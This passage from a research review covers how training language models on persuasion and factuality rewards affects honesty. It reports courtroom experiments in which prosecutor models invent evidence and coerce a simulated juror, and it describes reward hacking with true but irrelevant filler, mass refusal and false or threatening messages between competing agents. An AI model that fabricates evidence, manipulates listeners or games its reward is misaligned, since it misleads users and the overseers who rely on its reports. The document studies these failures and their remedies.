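In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and complained that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. The prosecutor's second speech quoted a note in one defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described a surveillance video from a public house, with times to the minute. Neither the note nor the video was on the list, and no court of that period could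 have had such a video.

The prosecutor could see from the juror's objection which detail would be worth most, but that detail wasn't on the list. This may be why stubborn jurors led to more invention. After training with them, nearly every case included at least one invented claim, compared with 73% after training with neutral jurors. The fixed list probably adds to the pressure to invent, because a prosecutor with a weak case has little left to say by the third speech.

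Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models on other tasks, as a seller describing a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models made substantially more false claims than they had before the training, and the larger one made more than twice as many.

### Which arguments moved the juror

Wei and colleagues then asked whether the reward favoured dishonest arguments in particular. They listed 42 persuasion strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable. The unacceptable ones are either distortive, such as inventing evidence or misrepresenting a real item, or coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to report. In 8,800 trials, the two models argued the test cases under many prompts, some of which allowed only one strategy.

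A simple correlation between strategies and verdicts would be misleading, because some cases are easier to win and some prompts work better than others. So they subtracted both effects:

ỹ = y − α − β and x̃ = x − α′ − β′.

Here y is the juror's final belief, and x is 1 if the prosecutor used the strategy and 0 if not. The α terms remove what is typical of the prompt and model, and the β terms remove what is typical of the case. If the juror usually ends at 0.80 in a strong case, a final belief of 0.85 counts as only 0.05 better than expected. The correlation between x̃ and ỹ shows whether using a strategy was associated with better results than expected.

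Misrepresentation, coercion of beliefs and invented evidence were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations. But some acceptable strategies also had positive correlations, including logical argument and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point). A model can therefore be rewarded for either honest or dishonest arguments, and training can converge on whichever kind it produces more easily.

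These correlations don't show that the inventions persuaded the juror. A prosecutor that is losing may be more likely to invent something, which would make invention look less effective than it is. On the other hand, more fluent attempts may contain more inventions and persuade better for other reasons. The result also differs from the 2025 political experiments, where false claims added almost nothing to persuasion, but those listeners were free to doubt the claims.

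### Lying or failing to notice

A model that invents a note might be lying deliberately, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or it might not recognise that the note isn't in the evidence, which they call hallucination. Most researchers use "hallucination" more broadly.

To separate them, they collected 100 invented claims each from the start of training, step 50 and step 100, then had the model from each stage judge whether the claims were true. In the direct version, the model saw the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, it was back in the trial just before the speech containing the invented claim, and the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

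Given the same false claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. They also accepted more in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. Training seems to have made the models worse at spotting false claims, even though the claims they invented became easier to recognise as false. Wei and colleagues conclude that at least some of the fabrication isn't deliberate.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because every claim in the test was supposed to be false. Training a model for 100 steps to argue for one side could well make it more inclined to answer "true", which would produce the same pattern. Some of the claims may also have been poor examples. In an 1804 case about a man shot after rumours of a ghost, the sample claim is that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night, but the definition of an invented claim excludes statements about what is absent.

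The models' written reasoning doesn't fit either explanation neatly. In a forgery case, the larger model faced a juror who was already 92% sure of guilt. It reasoned about what would remove the remaining doubt, such as a handwriting expert, a bank record and a witness, and then presented versions of these as numbered items of evidence, apparently without considering whether it had them.

In another case, the smaller model had a list of forbidden strategies, and its reasoning included a statement that it would make no false claims. It then produced a letter dated 1 November 1849, "just one week before" an assault that actually took place two days later, on 3 November. This looks more like the indifference to truth that Liang and colleagues tried to measure in their shopping assistant. If so, whether the model "knows" it is inventing may depend on whether something makes it check.

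### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to define all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbid the 11 unacceptable ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of different unacceptable strategies per case by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

They also fine-tuned the models on 614 honest sets of speeches, written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini. This helped more at first, but both remedies wore off quickly once the models trained for belief change alone. The models fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's speeches stayed somewhat more honest than the others.

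A penalty in the reward lasted better. The new reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f − 0.3 × k,

where k is the number of different unacceptable strategies that another model found in the speeches. All the penalised models also had the list of rules in their prompts. The results for the smaller and larger models were:

| Starting point | Fewer unacceptable strategies before reinforcement learning | Fewer after 200 steps with the penalty | Gain in belief shift after 200 steps |
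|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.2%, 13.8% | 56.7%, 55.3% | 27.3%, 26.0% |
| Rules and the model's own honest speeches | 19.2%, 27.2% | Similar to rules only | Similar to rules only |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's honest speeches | 45.1%, 16.4% | 72.1%, 60.5% | 31.0%, 48.5% |

The penalty made the models less persuasive. Without it, belief shift rose to 0.86, a gain of about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The best combination, which used GPT-5.4-mini's speeches, matched GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in balancing persuasion and honesty on the same task.

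Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, while distortive ones such as inventing evidence proved harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counts each kind of strategy only once, so a prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one document or ten. If a forged confession raises the juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.90, the prosecutor gains 0.45 and loses 0.30, even if the checker always catches the forgery. Penalizing every invented claim would at least offset some of the gain from each further invention.

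Honest argument can still work when the evidence is good. In the case of the sailor's clothes, GPT-5.4-mini and the smaller model trained with the penalty both relied on the listed evidence that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a locked room and that the defendants had lied about whether the room existed. The juror's belief rose to 35% after the smaller model's speech and 82% after GPT-5.4-mini's.

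In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalised false beliefs in the listener instead of forbidden strategies. They designed the house-selling task that Wei and colleagues borrowed. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares how wrong a buyer is about the house before and after the conversation. It rises if a buyer starts with no idea whether the house has a garage and ends up sure of one that doesn't exist. It also catches statements that are literally true but misleading. Belief misalignment correlated with people's ratings of deception at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

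Training against this misalignment measure lowered it to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size. Success at the selling task was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Honesty may not explain that drop, because a model that Abdulhai and colleagues trained only for success also scored 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations roughly halved the deception, to a misalignment of 0.25, and barely reduced success, to 0.52. However, they didn't then train that model for persuasion, and such training undid the similar remedy in the courtroom setting.

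### Teaching the model to recognise inventions

If prosecutors invent evidence because they can't distinguish it from genuine evidence, teaching them the difference should help. Wei and colleagues added a second training task in which the model judged whether a piece of evidence was genuine.

Invented claims averaged about 10 words and real evidence about 33, so a model could have done well on these examples by calling short claims false. The researchers therefore added real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence that was only reworded.

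The models became almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but they used about as many unacceptable strategies as models without this training. The penalty reduced those strategies without making the models much better at recognising fabrications.

This is fairly strong evidence that failure to recognise inventions isn't the main cause. The reward in these runs still depended only on the juror's belief, so it didn't discourage the model from including invented notes, even if it could now identify them. Recognition might matter more if inventions were penalised, since a model that can identify them can avoid them more easily.

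### Would real people respond the same way?

A simulated audience may reward arguments that wouldn't persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed their mind. Eight language models read each post and reply, and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's mind.

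The models' agreement with the real outcomes, measured by Cohen's κ, was barely better than chance (κ = 0). It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, the model that played El and Zou's audience, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. Predicting one stranger's reaction is hard, though, so the models could still be right about what persuades people on average.

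Compared with people, the models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise and authoritative sources, and too little to emotional appeals. A persuader trained on their reactions might therefore learn to invent more experts and documents than a human audience would reward. But longer replies and links to outside sources were associated with success among both people and models, so a human audience wouldn't remove the incentive to fabricate.

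Testing on a different simulated audience isn't enough either, because the models share these biases. The courtroom remedies ranked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained against one listener also became more persuasive to listeners from two other model families. These results make it less likely that the persuader is exploiting a quirk of one model, but people might still not be fooled.

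The courtroom juror's instructions also made it unusually trusting. Real jurors hear from the defence and can expect someone to produce the note. El and Zou likewise note that real users might recognise and punish inventions. Wei and colleagues' results therefore apply best where listeners cannot check a claim and have some reason to believe the speaker, as with the customers in the shopping experiment.

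Researchers continue to build rewards of this kind. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (October 2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on changes in a simulated listener's attitude after every turn. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without that reward. They measured the listener's attitude with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, and none of them covered whether the persuader told the truth.

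The courtroom checks also relied on a model, the same one that played the juror. Computer science students reviewed its checks on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them, but they saw its answers before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. The 30 trials came only from untrained and penalised models, not from the models that invented the most. But inventions like the surveillance video are easy to identify, so checking errors are unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

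Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but nobody has published this experiment on a frontier model. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* by Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) at least shows that larger models make false claims when they compete. Thirteen frontier models, told to make a profit but given no extra training, ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails between them, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion, mostly false claims that the simulator's records contradicted. More successful models were no more honest than the others. The odds of an email containing such misconduct were 1.58 times as high when a business was running low on stock.

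## What happens when factual accuracy is added to the reward?

The courtroom penalty worked because a checker could compare every claim with a fixed list of evidence. Most questions have no such list, so rewarding accuracy requires an automatic procedure that finds evidence and scores answers against it. Training then favours the answers that this procedure scores highly.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

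FactScore, an early method of this kind, has a language model split an answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. "The stone bridge opened in 1887" becomes a claim about the material and another about the year. The method then looks for relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a second model judges whether they support each claim. A later method, VeriScore, uses web search and extracts only claims that someone could verify. If an answer makes T claims and S of them have support, its factual precision is

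P = S/T.

Precision ignores how much the answer says. VeriScore therefore also calculates recall, R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims expected of a good answer, and combines the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With K = 20, two answers to the same question might score:

| | 4 claims, all true | 20 claims, 16 true |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

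The longer answer contains twelve more true claims and four false ones. The short answer scores higher on precision, but the long one scores much higher on F1, so how much a model should risk saying depends on which score is used.

Rewarding precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, doesn't always discourage guessing. Adding a claim raises expected precision whenever its chance of being supported exceeds the answer's current precision. If five of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding a year with a 60% chance of being supported raises expected precision. If all ten are supported, adding any claim that might be unsupported lowers it.

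### Training on the score

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used FactScore instead of paying human fact-checkers, who needed about nine minutes per biography. They sampled several answers to each question from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model, scored them, and trained a Llama-2 model of the same size to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher share of correct claims. On biographies, that share rose from 68.7% to 88.0%. The model didn't achieve this just by making fewer claims, since correct claims rose from 13.5 to 19.3 per biography while incorrect ones fell from 6.5 to 2.8. But GPT-4 judged the new answers more fluent than the old ones only 33% of the time.

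*FLAME* also used this kind of training on fixed pairs. Reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to exploit the score, because the model keeps writing new answers and learns from those that score well.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) expected models to exploit rewards for factual accuracy. A model rewarded for precision could make one safe claim and stop, and one also rewarded for detail could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article. In an early experiment, their model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

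They therefore used a reward with three terms:

r = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × w.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail but counts only supported claims. In the third, w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

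In the example above, the first term gives 0.80 to the short answer and 0.76 to the long one. The short answer still scores higher with λ = 0.01 (0.82 to 0.79), but with λ = 0.1 the long one scores higher (1.05 to 0.96), even though it contains four errors.

### What each term changed

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten answers to each question, which reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then used reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The averages over six sets of questions were:

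| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
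| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not produce short answers here. The model made more supported claims than before and less than half as many unsupported ones, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail, but GPT-4o then preferred the original model's answers even more often. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the scores had been inflated by general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

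Such statements raise both the first term of the formula and the reward for detail. Suppose a biography makes ten claims and five are true, so that the first term is 5/11 = 0.45. If the model adds ten safe statements about the person's profession, the term rises to 15/21 = 0.71, even though the biography contains just as many false claims as before.

The relevance term largely corrected this. It lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, and raised the share of preferred answers from 43.5% to 54.4%. But its effect is limited by its weight, because winning the comparison adds at most 0.1 to the reward, less than the 0.26 that the padding gained in the example. When the researchers increased λ to 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims added about 0.07 to the reward, and the original model's answers were again preferred more often.

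With the heavier detail term, the model also made more unsupported claims (17.0, compared with 10.8 when the reward had no detail term). Precision barely changed, so the model made more errors mainly because it made more claims. This is a milder failure than learning to invent details, probably because the detail term doesn't reward claims that the checker rejects.

When the reward left out a quality, the model's answers got worse on that quality. This is fairly good evidence that the pattern holds generally, because the researchers changed one reward term at a time. However, they measured relevance only by another model's preference, and no people checked the answers. The reward for their main model includes precision and relevance but not detail.

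### When accuracy does produce brevity

Other experiments did find the expected retreat into saying less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, combined two kinds of reward for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was a truthfulness score, averaged over the answer's claims. The other used a checklist of facts that the model had stated in earlier samples and that Wikipedia supported. On questions about Wikipedia topics, the results were:

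| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The model trained on the truthfulness reward alone gained more precision than any other version, but its recall fell by nearly half. On another set of questions, a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 36.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the model trained on both rewards.

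This truthfulness score is a plain average, so one certain claim can earn the full score. The S/(T + 1) term gives a single true claim only 0.5 and ten true claims 0.91, which may partly explain why precision training didn't shorten answers in the earlier experiment. All of these runs also penalized excessive length.

A stricter option is to give no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no conflict with retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule padding can't offset an error, but in principle short answers are strongly favoured. If each claim is independently 95% likely to pass, an answer with four claims earns the reward 81% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. To preserve useful detail, the researchers relied on the penalty for departing from the starting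 model.

It seems to have worked for their Qwen3 models. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The score on a general test of helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a VeriScore reward. However, the checker detects only contradictions, so an invented detail too obscure to appear in the retrieved pages would pass. Models may be least accurate on such details.

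*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives credit only if every claim has support, but subtracts separate penalties for format and information density.

The advantage of all-or-nothing scoring may depend on the model and the measure. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a VeriScore reward across five sets of questions. Both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 from 61.5 to about 68. They added one or two points for Qwen3-14B and changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models by less than a point. F1 doesn't measure relevance, so some of the gains could come from padding.

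### Rerunning five methods

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) independently tested five methods, including *FLAME* and the three-part reward. The other three were FactAlign, which learns from labels on whole answers and single sentences, and KnowRL and FAITH, which train mainly on short questions with known answers.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each published result in its original setting, and none fully replicated. *FLAME* made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than standard training did, compared with the published 5.6. But its answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons with the standard model, against the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model was better than its starting point, but a version retrained without part of the original training data was worse. FAITH's gains appeared on two of four sets of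 questions and were smaller on average than published.

KnowRL's published gain reappeared, but it came from the model declining to answer more questions. The released model scored 5.7% on a set of 500 short factual questions, up from 2.0% before training. The score counts only the questions a model attempts, and training raised the share it declined from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

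This behaviour is unsurprising given the KnowRL reward, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 3p − 1, which exceeds the reward for declining only when p is above two thirds. In four of the researchers' training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. In a run with the paper's full procedure, it declined almost none, so the training settings also mattered.

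The researchers then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them in the same way. On 490 biographies, the results were:

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filtering for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| *FLAME* | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
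| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its typical biography is three words long, down from 274 before training. The biographies had already shrunk to three words after fine-tuning on short answers, before reinforcement learning began, so the reward wasn't the main cause. The reward can still favor short answers, because it accepts an answer that contains only part of the correct one.

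The three-part reward produced one other significant gain, of 0.017 in F1 on biographies after the relevance filter. This gain was not significant with a slightly different value of K.

These results are weaker evidence against the three-part reward than they may seem. The researchers trained with it for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. They also trained each method just once. The results show that a small amount of this training does little, but not whether the full amount works.

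### True filler and other shortcuts

The rerun clearly shows how the three-part reward can encourage irrelevant answers. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then wrote that garden designers consider climate and soil, and listed some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. Another answer described the Shaolin Temple instead of Shaolin, a humorist, and scored 0.84.

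Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler", and found that the reward rose with the number of such claims in a biography. They haven't shown that training on the reward caused the filler. The examples come from a run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but a second run with the full reward gave similar results. Filler also appeared in roughly two fifths of the long answers from every method that produced them. The model evidently already tended to produce filler, and longer training might strengthen that tendency.

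These answers fabricate nothing about Suarez, which is an improvement on an invented life story. But a model that only admitted ignorance would have got nothing from the precision term, because an answer with no claims scores 0/(0 + 1) = 0. Any claim with some chance of being true scores higher on average, so the term favours guessing over saying "I don't know", as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

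The models trained with the three-part method guessed more on short questions. The original model declined to answer 81% of them and got about 15% wrong. After training, it declined 41% and got about 53% wrong, while correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this change happened during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. But each fine-tuning answer was the most precise of ten long ones, so the same preference for making claims may have influenced the model at that stage.

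To see what else earned a high reward, the researchers scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The three-part reward scored its own model's answers higher only because the other answers failed its format check. KnowRL's reward gave little useful guidance on long answers, since part of it looks up Wikipedia pages by title and an open question has no matching title. KnowRL's biographies became longer and less precise. In these cases, the model could raise or maintain its score through format or length without becoming more accurate.

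The checking procedure also makes errors. It counts repeated claims separately, so calling someone a community leader twice can earn credit twice. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Claims it marks as unsupported are therefore often true, and precision probably understates accuracy. The relevance filter was correct on only 55% of the claims it removed, so the automatic counts may overstate the amount of filler.

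### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that such models were often less truthful than comparable models without this training:

| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
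|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure the share of truthful answers, and HaluEval measures how often a model picks the correct answer from two. OpenAI's o1 is an exception to the trend. The smaller Qwen model learned by imitating R1's reasoning, so its decline isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. It scored 11.6% on HaluEval, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to answer in the required form.

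Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar drop in long answers. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for V3, and it also made fewer supported claims. Qwen's reasoning model QwQ had lower precision than its counterpart (38.3% against 51.4%) but made more supported claims. Making more claims could explain some of QwQ's errors, but it does little to explain R1's. All these comparisons are between released models that differ in more than one part of their training.

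Li and Ng argue that the problem comes partly from rewarding only the final answer. If the model is right once in a hundred attempts, the other 99 earn no reward, so learning is slow and erratic. The model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that is rewarded, which increases the risk of false statements. It can also get stuck, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero and has no incentive to switch to another. This argument better explains why a model might fail to become more accurate than why it would become less accurate. A simpler contributing cause may be that a wrong answer is penalized no more than declining to answer.

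A reward for the final answer also does not penalise false steps in the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that training with such a reward made unfaithful reasoning worse in small models, even where the answers were correct. Its remedy is to reward or penalise individual steps. Gui, Li and colleagues' *FaithRL* (2026) also works at the level of steps, penalising unsupported ones while preserving valid partial reasoning.

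Li and Ng compare each sentence of the model's reasoning with supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. For example, if two of four sentences are supported, one is contradicted and one is neither supported nor contradicted, a correct answer earns 1 + (2 − 1)/4 = 1.25. The method also changes the direction of the update for individual sentences, so a false sentence becomes less likely even when the answer as a whole scores well.

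Training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its school mathematics score from 65.2% to 89.5%. The method also beat training on the same questions with a reward based only on the final answer. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison of released models.

The formula doesn't measure whether a supported sentence helps to answer the question. A model could therefore raise the average by restating the evidence, much as the biography writers could add facts about gardening. The trained model's responses were about as long as those from ordinary training, so it probably didn't add much padding, but it could have replaced useful steps with ones that were easier to support.

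## Can a model be trained to be only as specific as its knowledge allows?

Rewards based on retrieved evidence can penalize a model for stating the wrong year, but the model still needs a better option when it can't reliably produce the right one. It could decline to answer or give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be right. It will learn to do either only if the scoring favors these responses over a bad guess.

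### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models do the opposite, giving "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave it no credit at all. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale. Its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so inventing an answer may still score higher than admitting ignorance.

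Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect on two OpenAI models. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher despite making almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower score in the first test therefore reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

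The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence target t. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive, and answering is therefore worthwhile, only when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the target, t. This condition is a special case of the inequality for the bridge, in which the scorer catches every error and only true details earn a bonus.

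With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If an answer is 80% likely to be right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Giving 75% credit for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

The question has to state the target because the right level of caution depends on what the answer is for. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, the model has no information about how heavily a wrong answer will count.

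### The problem of partial answers

The rule sorts every response into right, wrong or abstaining, which leaves no proper place for "the 1880s". Suppose a model's information about the bridge supports the probabilities below, and t = 0.75:

| Answer | Chance of being true | Expected score if only the exact year counts | Expected score if any true answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 30% | −1.8 | −1.8 |
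| The 1880s | 85% | −3 | 0.4 |
| The nineteenth century | 99% | −3 | 0.96 |
| I don't know | – | 0 | 0 |

The model learns to say nothing under the strict grader, even though it could probably name the right decade. Under the lenient grader, it learns to name the century, because the vaguest answer is the safest. A grader would have to give more credit for the decade than for the century to make "the 1880s" the best answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete, and that models can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

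### Do models follow a stated target?

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They also tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the average scores were:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
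|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and so did the consistency check. But the check also lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

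These models had no special training for the task. In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow many different targets, the model made about as many errors whatever the target was. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of this failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

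That division can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and the other half abstain. With t = 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0. Subtracting the average (−0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.5) gives −1 and +1. With t = 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, but the same steps still give −1 and +1. The model therefore gets the same push towards abstaining at both targets.

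He and colleagues left out the division. Without it, the largest penalties could dominate training, so they also multiplied every reward by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. When b = 1 and t = 0.9, a right answer gets a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9. The scaling makes the rewards smaller, but the expected reward for answering is still positive only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

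They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and factual questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that one model can learn to adjust its caution on request, although 81% is short of the 90% target.

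The results were much worse for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one. These shortfalls imply that the models were right on only about 8% and 9% of the questions they chose to answer. When they had to answer every question, they were right on 5% and 8%. Training made them abstain more often but hardly improved their choice of which questions to answer.

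He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves the model with less information to tell a good answer from a bad one. A different method, which trains models to report a numerical confidence with each answer, had almost the same shortfalls. Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always abstain. But to abstain only when it should, the model has to detect when it doesn't know the answer.

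### Replacing an exact answer with a vaguer one

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed a way for a model to give a less specific answer instead of declining to answer. The method builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use questions with known answers to set how cautious the model should be.

The method first samples 100 answers to the same question from a model. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the most common answer becomes the starting point. The method then forms progressively larger sets by adding other answers, starting with those closest in meaning. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. Sets built in order of frequency would be hard to describe in a single phrase.

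For each set, GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest. Jiang and colleagues had to present the set as the beliefs of someone who might be mistaken, because otherwise GPT-4o often ignored the false answers.

The last step is to decide how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover. The researchers try different thresholds on held-out questions and measure how often the resulting claims are wrong. For the bridge, the versions might be:

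| Version | Answers covered, out of 100 | Error rate on held-out questions at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1887 | 40 | 45% |
| It opened between 1886 and 1888 | 65 | 28% |
| It opened in the 1880s | 82 | 15% |
| It opened in the 1880s or 1890s | 96 | 6% |

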